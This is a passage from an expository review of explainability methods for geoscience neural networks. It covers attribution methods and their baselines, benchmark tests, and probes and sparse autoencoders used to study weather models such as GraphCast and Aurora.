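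Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, divides the amount it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each had sent:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $x_i$ the value of neuron $i$ in the layer below and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 4 received 6 from one neuron and −2 from another. The basic rule gives them relevances of 6 and −2, which add up to 4. If the contributions had been 6 and −5.9, the rule would divide by 0.1 and the shares could become huge. A variant called the epsilon rule therefore adds a small number to the denominator. Another variant, α1β0, counts only positive contributions, so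 it gives all 4 to the first neuron.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. The method adds the inputs to the model one by one, notes how much the output changes when input $i$ joins, and averages this change over all possible orders:

$$A_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big]$$

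$N$ is the set of all inputs and $S$ is the set of those that have joined. Inputs that have not yet joined keep their baseline values. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so researchers use approximations for anything larger. One such approximation, Deep SHAP, computes Shapley values for small pieces of the network and passes them backwards, much as LRP does.

The methods differ most when inputs act together. The transport of moisture by wind is humidity times wind speed, so a humidity of 10 and a wind speed of 20 give a transport of 200. Input times gradient assigns 200 to each input, which adds up to 400, twice the actual transport. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients and Shapley values each assign 100 to humidity and 100 to wind. But if the output were humidity times the square of the wind speed, integrated gradients would assign two-thirds of the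 total to wind, while Shapley values would assign half. Neither is wrong, because the model does not determine how to divide an effect that needs both inputs.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also run the network on states that may never occur. A Shapley calculation can replace the temperature at one level with its baseline and leave the heights of the pressure surfaces unchanged, which breaks hydrostatic balance. The network was never trained on such a state, so its output there may mean little. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic models.

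### Four explanations of one temperature map

To show how much the baseline matters in a climate problem, Mamalakis and colleagues took 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100, trained a small network on 70 of them and tested it on the other ten. Its input was one simulation's map of yearly temperatures, with 10,512 grid points. Its task was to predict the global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations for that year, which cancels out natural ups and downs such as El Niño and leaves mainly the warming signal. The average error was about 0.07 °C. They then explained a single prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022, relative to four baselines:

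| Baseline | Network's output there | Total to explain | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Tropics, subtropics and mid-latitudes |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, mid-latitude oceans |

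The Himalayas matter a great deal for the difference between 2022 and the nineteenth century but hardly show up against a baseline of zero, even though all four maps explain the same prediction by the same network. With the 2025 baseline, the attribution map did not highlight that year's strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore such patterns, as its task required.

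Input times gradient and the usual forms of LRP implicitly use a baseline of zero, so the choice of units can change the result. For example, the model $F = 2T$, with $T$ in degrees Celsius, becomes $F = 2(T_K - 273.15)$ when the temperature is in kelvins. It still predicts 30 at 15 °C, but input times gradient now assigns the temperature a contribution of about 576 instead of 30. Many researchers subtract the mean from each input before training, which makes the average state the baseline. This is often reasonable, but Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscientists using these methods typically did not discuss the baseline.

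### Early uses

The first applications were often to problems with known answers. In 2020 Benjamin Toms, Elizabeth Barnes and Imme Ebert-Uphoff used LRP on a network that distinguished El Niño from La Niña years. Climate scientists know which part of the Pacific should matter for this task, so they can easily judge a relevance map.

In 2021, Zachary Labe and Barnes trained a network to predict the decade from a map of a year's temperature anomalies in climate simulations. Using LRP, they identified the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia as key regions. This result is more interesting than the El Niño one and harder to check, because nobody knew beforehand which regions a network would use to date a map.

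Others used attribution to simplify their models. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2022 network for predicting fine-particle air pollution in which a small subset of the inputs accounted for about 80% of the relevance. A network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as the original, so the remaining inputs were unnecessary for accuracy. The retained inputs don't necessarily cause the pollution, since they may be proxies for other inputs they correlate with.

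### Tests with a known answer

With real data, no one can look up the true attribution. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore built an artificial problem in which they knew it. They generated a million random maps of sea surface temperature anomalies at 458 grid points, with the same correlations between places as in real observations. They then gave each grid point its own function and defined the target as the sum:

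$$y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each $C_i$ was a piecewise linear function with five break points and random slopes. Neighbouring points had similar functions, and every function was zero at an anomaly of zero. Because the target is the sum of these functions, the true contribution of point $i$ relative to a zero baseline is $C_i(x_i)$.

A network with six hidden layers learned this function from 900,000 of the maps and reached an R² slightly above 0.99 on the other 100,000. A linear regression reached only 0.65. The attribution maps from input times gradient, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true maps. So did those from occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output. The gradient's average correlation was almost zero, probably because the anomalies are negative about half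 the time, and sensitivity and contribution then tend to have opposite signs, as in the example with $T = -5$. The gradient was therefore a poor map of contributions, although it still measured sensitivity.

The α1β0 rule also gave some inputs the wrong sign. In one example, the Atlantic lowered the predicted value, but the rule marked the whole ocean as raising it, because α1β0 gives every input the sign of the prediction.

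Even the best correlation, 0.8, is noticeably below 1. Part of the gap may arise because the network learned the function closely but not exactly, so the comparison cannot fully separate the method's errors from the network's. The benchmark is also an easy case for attribution because its inputs never interact the way humidity and wind do.

The ranking changed when the group tested convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) used a network that classified pictures of circular and square frames by which shape covered more pixels. It was right on more than 99% of 50,000 test pictures. Relative to a blank picture, every pixel in a square frame counts toward the answer "square", and every pixel in a circular frame counts against it.

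| Method | Sea temperature benchmark | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | measures sensitivity, so no direct comparison |
| Input times gradient | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, α1β0 | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, mixed rules | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |

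The values for circles and squares come from a few example pictures, though the researchers report the same general ranking across many. The top-ranked method used the basic rule in some layers and α1β0 in others. It avoided much of the noise in deep networks' gradients, whose values at neighbouring pixels can differ almost at random.

The winning mixed rule also had a weakness. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed exactly the same. Most of the LRP rules, including the mixed one, then gave no relevance to the body of the frames and highlighted their outlines instead. The change did not affect Deep SHAP or a coarser version of the mixed rule.

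They also tried the methods on a climate problem, counting atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. The network was correct only 62% of the time. For one correct prediction, the gradient-based maps were mostly noise, while several others highlighted the winds around the two rivers that experts had marked. The group concluded that no method was always best and recommended using several together. But agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because some are nearly the same calculation. For networks that use the common ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the basic LRP rule and input times gradient give identical maps.

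Higgs and colleagues tested seven methods on a problem in which the inputs do interact, the Lorenz system of 1963, a chaotic set of three equations for simplified convection. A network learned to predict the three variables a short time ahead with an R² of 0.9999. The researchers calculated reference sensitivities and attributions directly from the equations, using a separate formula for each family of methods. For all methods except α1β0, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the reference for another. Two methods can therefore give very different results even when both work as designed.

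The same experiment compared the attributions with the network's accuracy. The network forecast well in the lobes, where a small error barely grows, but its attributions there were furthest from the references. In the unstable corridor between the lobes, its forecasts were worse and its attributions were closer to the references. Higgs and colleagues suggest that where errors do not grow, a network can have many wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Forecast error was only weakly correlated with their measure of local instability (rank correlation 0.23), and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds in operational weather models. Comparisons of such models' gradients with those of physics-based models have so far given mixed results.

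### Ranking methods without a known answer

For real problems, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, proposed choosing a method by five criteria:

- *Robustness*: a little noise in the input should change the map only a little.
- *Faithfulness*: masking the inputs with the highest relevance should change the prediction.
- *Complexity*: a small number of inputs should hold most of the relevance.
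- *Localisation*: the relevance should fall in a region that the researcher expects to matter.
- *Randomisation*: the map should change if the network's weights change, or if the method explains a different answer.

One study repeated Labe and Barnes's task of dating temperature maps and scored each explanation method against a random relevance map. All methods were similarly robust. Integrated gradients, LRP and input times gradient did well on faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomisation, while the gradient and its smoothed versions did well on randomisation but worse on the other two. The choice of method would also have affected a climate scientist's conclusions. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the basic LRP rule gave relevance of opposite signs to some of the same areas and differed over the North Atlantic. Both used a baseline of zero, so the baseline cannot explain the disagreement.

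Some of the criteria are open to dispute. Higgs and colleagues argue that near a tipping point a small change in the input should change the explanation, so a correct method could score poorly on robustness. They also object that masking single inputs creates physically impossible states. Localisation has a more basic problem, because Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic as the expected region based on Labe and Barnes, who had used LRP to identify it as important. A high localisation score therefore partly reflects agreement with an earlier attribution map.

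Randomisation is the most useful of the five as a basic check. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in 2018. The researcher replaces or disturbs the trained weights, layer by layer, and recomputes the map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map stays much the same, it mostly reflects the input picture. This may be why methods that multiply by the input score worse here, since the input doesn't change with the weights and its pattern carries over into the product. A map that passes the check can still be wrong, because it can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them.

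### Aurora and the Great Storm of 1987

In June 2026, *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) applied LRP to a small version of Microsoft's Aurora, one of the large weather transformers, running on ERA5 data. It analyzed the Great Storm of October 1987, which hit southern England and northern France. Aurora could have relied on fixed geography, because its input includes the position of every point on the globe, which it could use to learn what usually happens in each place.

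The analysis of Aurora used the epsilon rule, with extra code to return relevance to the right place on the map after the model's internal shifts of the grid. It started from the hidden state in the middle of the network rather than from a forecast value, set everything outside Europe to zero, and passed the remainder backwards to the input. The resulting maps therefore show which inputs contributed to Aurora's internal representation of Europe, and only indirectly which ones shaped its forecast.

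For the storm, the relevance of temperature, wind and pressure was concentrated at the cyclone's head and along its fronts. The researchers also found a connection between surface winds and hidden-state features for the air near 150 hPa, roughly 13 to 14 km up, and took it as a sign that Aurora links a surface storm to the flow above it. On a calm day, 1 January 2020, the relevance maps differed between variables and followed fixed features such as the mountains of Scandinavia.

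Kasteleyn and Lucic then masked the 1% of pixels with the highest relevance in a region covering the North Atlantic and Europe, and measured how much Aurora's forecast of sea-level pressure over Europe changed. The mean squared change was 3.31 times as large as when they masked a random 1%, so the typical change in pressure was about 1.8 times as large. They conclude that Aurora prioritizes physically relevant features and does not rely on static geographical shortcuts.

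The test supports the more modest conclusion that the highlighted pixels mattered more to this forecast than random ones. Most random pixels lie in quiet weather, so masking the strongest winds, without using an attribution method, might have had a similar effect to masking the highlighted pixels. The experiment never masked geography separately. A test for a geographical shortcut would change the terrain or position information, keep the weather the same and measure how much the forecast changes. If anything, the calm-day map suggests that the model makes some use of geography, which is not necessarily a fault, since mountains influence the weather.

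The method may also have exaggerated the storm's importance. The epsilon rule is close to input times gradient, which gives large values where the input is far from its average, as in a severe storm. The paper reports no check with randomised weights, which could have shown how much of the pattern came from Aurora's training.

Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge that they studied only the small version of the model and that the attribution covers one storm and one method. They also note that the other half of the study, which compares the hidden states of stormy and calm days, defines storms by wind speed alone, which can't separate a brief burst of wind from a rotating system. They call the work an initial audit and recommend repeating it on many kinds of weather.

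### Sensible maps and right reasons

Many studies, including this one, infer from a sensible-looking map of important inputs that a network is right for the right reasons. This inference is sound only if the map describes the network correctly and the network uses the highlighted inputs the way nature does. The benchmarks show that the map can be wrong even for very accurate networks. Even a perfect map can't establish that the network uses the inputs as nature does, because it shows only where the important inputs are, not what the network does with them.

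The convection network of Brenowitz and Bretherton treated the moisture that storms leave aloft as a cause of rain. An attribution map would probably have highlighted the moist air above the storms, and many meteorologists would have found that convincing. Brenowitz and Bretherton found the fault with gradients, the simplest method, but they had earlier storm experiments to compare the network's responses with.

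A sensible map is still some evidence that a network has learned the right relation, but it is weaker evidence if a shortcut would often produce such a map too. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to have learned the right relation or a shortcut, and that the right relation would produce a sensible map 90% of the time. Seeing one should raise the researcher's confidence in the right relation from 50% to 90% if a shortcut would produce a sensible map only 10% of the time, but only to 60% if a shortcut would produce one 60% of the time. The second case seems closer to what happens in earth science, because causes and their by-products usually occur in the same places, and some methods produce maps that resemble the input whatever the network has learned.

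A map that highlights unexpected inputs can be more informative than one that highlights expected ones. Such a map revealed the source tag on the horse pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the tag's effect by changing the pictures. Most studies with reassuring maps skip this second step.

Experts make the problem worse when they stop looking as soon as they see the map they expected. Five methods and four baselines give twenty possible maps of one prediction, and one of them probably matches the textbook. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye invites this kind of selection and reinforces the expert's biases. Specialists may also disagree about what looks physical, especially in complicated problems. Yet Higgs and colleagues find that most attribution studies still depend on an expert to separate real signals from artefacts, because there is usually nothing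 else to compare the maps with. Researchers can at least choose the method and baseline in advance and write down the map they expect before computing the real one. Otherwise they will check a surprising map for errors but publish a familiar one unchecked, even though the same fault in the method could have produced either.

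## What the hidden layers represent

Attribution maps show which inputs are important to a network but not what the network does with them, so researchers look at its hidden states to find out. A hidden state is usually said to represent a quantity if a simple calculation can recover that quantity from it. For example, GraphCast's hidden state would represent humidity if a weighted sum of the 512 numbers at each mesh node came close to the humidity there.

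A network can represent a quantity without using it. Each GraphCast step adds an update to the numbers a node already holds, so information that enters early tends to stay, even if later steps don't use it. If the encoder copied the height of the ground into the hidden state and no later step used it, a researcher could still recover that height from layer 12. Only an intervention (changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the forecast) can show whether the network uses the information. A network can't use information it doesn't hold, but showing that information is absent is harder than showing that it is present, because it may be there in a form that a simple calculation misses.

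### Probes in river and weather networks

To train a probe, the kind of small model that estimated the force from the orbit network's hidden state, researchers run the network on past data, save its hidden states, match each one with the true value of some quantity from another record, and fit a formula such as

$$\hat{q} = w\cdot h + b \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state. Training the probe adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the network unchanged. The value $\hat{q}$ estimates an amount, such as the depth of snow, and $p$ is the probability that something is present, such as a heatwave. Researchers keep probes this simple because a large probe could learn to compute the answer from simpler information in the hidden state, and its success would then not show that the network had learned it.

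Hydrologists took up the method early. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) studied a network that had learned to predict river flow from the weather, without any data on soil moisture or snow. They asked whether the numbers it carries from day to day reflect the water stored in soil and snow. A simple regression on those numbers recovered both, and Lees and colleagues found that the results held up under different initial conditions. Hydrologists deliberately build a soil-moisture store into process-based models, but the network apparently developed something similar in training because last week's rain still affects today's river. However, networks of this type later predicted implausible changes in flow under warming, so a recognisable soil store in the past climate does not guarantee a realistic response to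 a new one.

Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, applied probes to the hidden state that Microsoft's Aurora computes from its input before it starts forecasting. They looked for the boundary between land and sea, extreme heat in Europe, and unstable air that favours thunderstorms. They measured instability with the K-index, which is high when the air cools quickly with height and its lower layers are moist. They report precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds.

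| Probe target | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or sea | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Heat above the 75th percentile | 95.7% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Heat above the 99th percentile | 99.0% | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| Instability, K-index threshold 20 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Instability, K-index threshold 35 | 99.3% | 93.6% | 92.1% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe detects rare events. The three figures for the most extreme heat imply that only about 3% of the cases were extreme, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have been right about 97% of the time. The actual probe missed a fifth of the extreme cases.

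Richards and Balan conclude that Aurora learns physically consistent features. The evidence for this is weak, because Aurora receives the land–sea mask and the near-surface temperature as inputs, and the K-index follows from temperatures and humidities that it also receives. The probes therefore show mainly that the encoder preserves its inputs. Running the same probes on the raw inputs, or on an Aurora with random parameters, could have shown whether training added anything, but the study reports neither comparison. The data also cover only two and a half days in July 2024, and Richards and Balan don't describe how they separated test cases from training cases. They also infer from the wide gap between the probe's scores for land and sea that the model relies heavily on this distinction, but those scores can't show what Aurora's later layers do with the information.

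### Many meanings for one number

A probe can detect only a quantity that the researcher has chosen in advance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents a way to explore hidden states without choosing one. The user circles a region on the map, and the tool uses principal component analysis to find the combination of numbers that varies most among the hidden states there. It then maps this combination over the whole globe. Hidden states have to be condensed in some such way because even the small version of GraphCast produces about 84 million hidden numbers in a single six-hour step.

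For a trough of low pressure over North America in March 2016, the leading combination showed a negative patch to the west and a positive one to the east, and the same pattern appeared at other troughs across the northern mid-latitudes. For a circle around the Sahel, the leading combination followed humidity, even in swirls over the Atlantic, though the match weakened towards 50 degrees of latitude. Tempest and colleagues present these as preliminary case studies and judged the matches by eye.

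Number 464 of the 512 was prominent in both cases. Number 360 contributed to the trough pattern but was also often strongly active over most of Africa. Individual numbers therefore seem to have no single meaning, as researchers had already found in language models. A network can represent more things than it has numbers if each thing has its own direction, or mixture of the 512 numbers, and the directions can overlap.

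### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and at some node they were 3 and 4. Taken one at a time, they suggest that two things are going on. But if one of the network's directions is (0.6, 0.8), the same state is 5 times that direction, and a single thing explains it. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions. It is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

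$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{k} z_k\,d_k$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ maps the hidden state $h$ to a score for each direction. The TopK operation keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder then multiplies each remaining direction $d_k$ by its score $z_k$ and adds the results to a constant $b$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts the directions and the scoring so that $\hat{h}$ comes close to $h$. Each direction is a dictionary feature, and $z_k$ is its activation.

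MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, were the first to apply the method to GraphCast. They ran the full-resolution model for one step from every six-hourly state in 40 years of ERA5, which gave 2.39 billion hidden states at each layer. They focused on layer 8, halfway through the model. They tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 directions, with between 16 and 256 active at any node, but most of their results come from a dictionary of 4,096 with 32 active. These settings are a compromise, because more active directions reconstruct the hidden state better but make it harder to interpret. They also added a penalty to revive directions that had stopped being active anywhere, a common problem in this kind of training.

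The autoencoder's training makes no reference to weather, so the 4,096 directions it returns are unnamed. Researchers then have to find out whether any of them matches something a meteorologist would recognise.

### Scoring a match

To check whether a dictionary feature marks tropical cyclones, one can compare the set $A$ of mesh nodes where it is active with the set $M$ of nodes that lie inside a cyclone. The usual score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

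$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|A\cap M|}{|A|+|M|}$$

If a storm covers 40 nodes and the dictionary feature is active at 60, 25 of them inside the storm, then precision is 0.42 (25/60), recall is 0.63 (25/40) and F1 is 0.5 (50/100), where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy would be useless because nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to 1, so a detector that never responded would be right 99.99% of the time but have an F1 of 0.

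### Cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking

MacMillan and Ouellette used a dataset of maps on which people had outlined extreme weather events to train a separate probe on each dictionary feature for the years 2019 to 2021. The best cyclone detector, feature 3243, had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the 512 original numbers. It was active in all the major cyclone basins and followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

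Part of this contrast probably comes from the scoring. Cyclones are so rare that a number that was active at 90% of cyclone nodes and 1% of the others would still have an F1 below 0.02, because false alarms would far outnumber hits. Dictionary features are zero at most nodes by construction, which limits their false alarms. MacMillan and Ouellette also compared one dictionary feature with one number at a time. They do not report a probe on all 512 numbers together or on an input such as low-level vorticity, the local spin of the wind. They note that a supposed hurricane feature might only mark strong vorticity, and as a further test they amplified the feature during a forecast and observed how the storm responded.

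For atmospheric rivers, the sparse autoencoder helped much less. One of the original numbers already had an F1 of 0.30, better than the best dictionary feature from one of the autoencoders, perhaps because atmospheric rivers are closely correlated with the amount of water vapour in the air. But meteorologists measure an atmospheric river's strength by its vapour transport, which depends on wind as well as humidity. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast forecasts this transport 10 to 25% better than the high-resolution IFS along the west coast of North America. During a storm there in February 2019, dictionary feature 1820 was strongly active where vapour transport was high and did not simply follow the moisture.

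MacMillan and Ouellette's search for atmospheric blocking failed, with a best F1 of 0.1. A blocking high is a large area of high pressure that stays in place for days and diverts the usual westerly winds. GraphCast may not represent blocking as a separate thing, or it may represent it across many dictionary features, which probes on single features would miss. The definition may also not suit the model, since a high counts as blocking largely because it lasts, and GraphCast receives only two states, six hours apart, as input.

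### Sea ice, seasons and the mesh

Many of GraphCast's dictionary features follow a daily or yearly cycle. Some are active over deserts by day, others over rainforests or along the tropical rain belt. Two follow the yearly growth and retreat of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, which it could do because winter air is much colder over ice than over open water.

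They also acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, and GraphCast's inputs include the time of year, the sunlight and the position of every point, so a dictionary feature that tracked the polar winter would follow the ice quite well without any information about ice. Subtracting the average seasonal cycle would be a stricter test. If the feature still followed the ice in years with unusually little of it, the time of year could not explain the match.

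Such tests matter because dictionary features can have daily and seasonal rhythms even when the model is untrained. MacMillan and Ouellette found these rhythms when they trained another sparse autoencoder on a GraphCast whose parameters were still random. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the rhythms of sunlight and temperature survive in the hidden states. A daily or yearly cycle in a feature is therefore no evidence that GraphCast has learned anything.

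The two sets of dictionary features did differ in other ways. Judged by eye, the 20 most active features from the trained model looked much more like weather patterns, while those from the random model mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. MacMillan and Ouellette do not give the best cyclone F1 for the random model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.48 is due to training. A cyclone disturbs wind and pressure so strongly that even random hidden states probably carry some trace of it.

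Other dictionary features follow GraphCast's own construction. Only some mesh nodes have long-range connections, and a few dictionary features are active in patterns that match the mesh instead of the weather. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, devised a test for them. They turned the atmospheric input around the globe by angles from 45 to 270 degrees and compared each dictionary feature's new activations with the old ones, first at the same mesh nodes and then at the places to which the weather had moved:

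$$s = \text{corr}(\text{rotated},\ \text{same nodes}) - \text{corr}(\text{rotated},\ \text{moved nodes})$$

A dictionary feature that responds to weather should move with the weather and have a negative $s$. Six features had an $s$ of at least 0.5 at all five angles, so they stayed with the mesh. MacMillan and Ouellette call such features spurious and undesirable for interpretation, but leave open whether they harm the forecasts.

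### Five decompositions of the same hidden states

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and starting from different ones can produce a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, found this problem especially pronounced in the TopK type, which is the type used on GraphCast. A cyclone feature that appeared in one run but not in the next would be weak evidence about the weather model.

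Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a group led from Tsinghua University, checked this for cyclones in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They trained five sparse autoencoders from different random starts at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, 80 in all, using the same type and size of dictionary as before. The training data were hidden states from 1979 to 2017, and the group then examined 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 at 2,115 six-hourly times. Each storm's area extended to the distance where its winds fell to 34 knots.

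At layer 8, all five decompositions had a dictionary feature that located cyclones, but the best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so at least one run had no clear cyclone feature, only several partial ones. Liu and colleagues give the most detail on the decomposition with an F1 of 0.512, the most favourable of the five.

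Even that leading dictionary feature, number 613, followed storms unevenly. When Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019, the feature activated weakly and covered only part of the storm. On 1 September, when Dorian was at extreme intensity, the F1 score reached 0.846, then dropped as the storm decayed. Feature 613 therefore seems to respond to well-organised cyclones more than to cyclones in general.

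Liu and colleagues also wanted to know how the other attributes of a storm are represented. For intensity, they compared a dictionary feature's highest activation inside the storm with the storm's deepest drop in pressure, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. For pressure structure, they correlated the pattern of activation around the storm with the pattern of low pressure, which gave number 613 a median of 0.644. To measure how widely each attribute was spread over the dictionary, they gave every dictionary feature a share $p_i$ of the total score and computed an effective number:

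$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This measure would be 10 if ten dictionary features had equal shares of the score, and 1 if a single feature had all of it. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The overlap between position and pressure structure was concentrated in about four features. Liu and colleagues describe this as a distributed but partially bundled organisation. They found it again in the other four decompositions and in all the layers, although the individual dictionary features changed.

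The figure of 703 for intensity is hard to interpret because the measure favors any dictionary feature whose scaled activation is closer to the storm's scaled intensity than zero is. A feature could pass by staying near the value for a typical storm, whether the actual storm was strong or weak. The figure may therefore mean that hardly any dictionary feature tracks intensity in particular.

The comparison across the five runs is also biased towards finding that position is spread over several features, because it uses only the four best position features from each run. In the most detailed run, their F1 scores were 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. The best feature scored two and a half times as high as the second, yet the formula still gives an effective number of 3.08 out of 4. It is therefore less informative that "three to four features" recurs across runs than that a fairly good top feature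 does.

Some of the bundling may also come from the storms. A cyclone's centre is where its pressure is lowest, so anything that marks that position will partly match the pressure pattern. Liu and colleagues name this as one of three possible sources, along with GraphCast's encoding and the autoencoder's design choices, and say their analysis can't separate them.

At each layer, they took the dictionary feature that best matched the cyclone's present position and compared the same activation with the storm's position six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 on, it matched the later position better, and from layer 9 on, it also matched the later pressure structure better. Intensity showed no clear shift. The change in position fits Beylich and colleagues' finding that forecasts decoded from successive layers improve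 gradually.

The shift is also harder than most such findings to explain as information carried over from the input, since the input doesn't include the storm's future position. GraphCast receives two past states and could estimate that position by continuing the storm's recent motion, so the shift doesn't show that it has learned what steers a cyclone. But the storm's position in the hidden states does seem to move forward through the network, across all five decompositions taken together.

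Liu and colleagues report that Mathai, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast*, found dictionary features that track how intense an atmospheric river is, not just where it is, and that persist from layer to layer. However, Mathai and colleagues trained only one sparse autoencoder per layer, so nobody knows yet whether a different random start would produce the same intensity features.

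The hidden states may hold stable information even if the dictionary changes between runs. In the example with two numbers, another run might describe the state (3, 4) with directions close to (0.6, 0.8), on either side of it. The individual directions would differ, but together they could still represent the same state. In *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that dictionary features that vary with the random start can still fall within groups of directions that recur. This makes "the cyclone feature" a doubtful phrase for GraphCast, but a claim that its hidden state contains cyclone information is easier to support.

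### A nonlinear variant

The autoencoder's settings affect its results, as does its random start. MacMillan and Ouellette found that dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 features worked best for cyclones. They suspect that larger dictionaries split the cyclone feature into regional versions, such as one for hurricanes and one for typhoons. The number of things a network appears to represent therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

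The results may also depend on the autoencoder's formula. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) argues that weather often involves thresholds, and that an ordinary sparse autoencoder handles these badly because its response is a straight line once a score is above zero. Cheon's version learns a separate response curve for each dictionary feature. When it was applied to SONNY, a small weather transformer with 20.5 million parameters, 975 of its 1,024 dictionary features were live, compared with 566 for an ordinary autoencoder.

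One of the 975 was most active over western Europe during the record heatwave of June 2019, and its map overlapped the blocking high that caused the heat. The closest match from the ordinary autoencoder was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, however, both versions placed a dictionary feature within 3 degrees of the storm. Cheon calls the curves essential for interpreting weather models, but one heatwave is limited evidence for that claim.

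The counts of live features are also not directly comparable, because the two methods define "live" differently. In an ordinary autoencoder, a dictionary feature counts as live if it has ever been active. In the nonlinear version, its response curve must rise above 1.4021, a threshold Cheon chose to separate two clusters of curves. The typical nonlinear feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, so it was not very selective unless its activity stayed within a small area. The nonlinear version also reconstructed the hidden states slightly less well, explaining 84.2% of their variance, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary autoencoder. Cheon studied mainly one layer of one model, and calls for a more principled threshold.

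Cheon also traces the heatwave feature back to two dictionary features in the first layer, with correlations of 0.90 and −0.897 over 500 days, and describes the three as a circuit. The 500 days come from two full years, so the seasonal cycle alone could produce strong correlations between any features that respond to warm or cold conditions.

### Hand-picked examples and chance labels

Researchers can choose from a dictionary of 4,096 features, and they publish the maps that look like weather. MacMillan and Ouellette say openly that for atmospheric rivers they show the second-best dictionary feature, because the best was active in far fewer places. Cheon ranked the live features by how concentrated their maps were and presented two. These examples show that recognisable dictionary features exist, but not that they are typical. In the most detailed run of Liu and colleagues, 3,589 dictionary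 features had usable scores on all three cyclone measures, and most had an F1 for position below 0.1. Low scores are expected because the dictionary has to cover all the world's weather, but they leave most of the dictionary unexplained.

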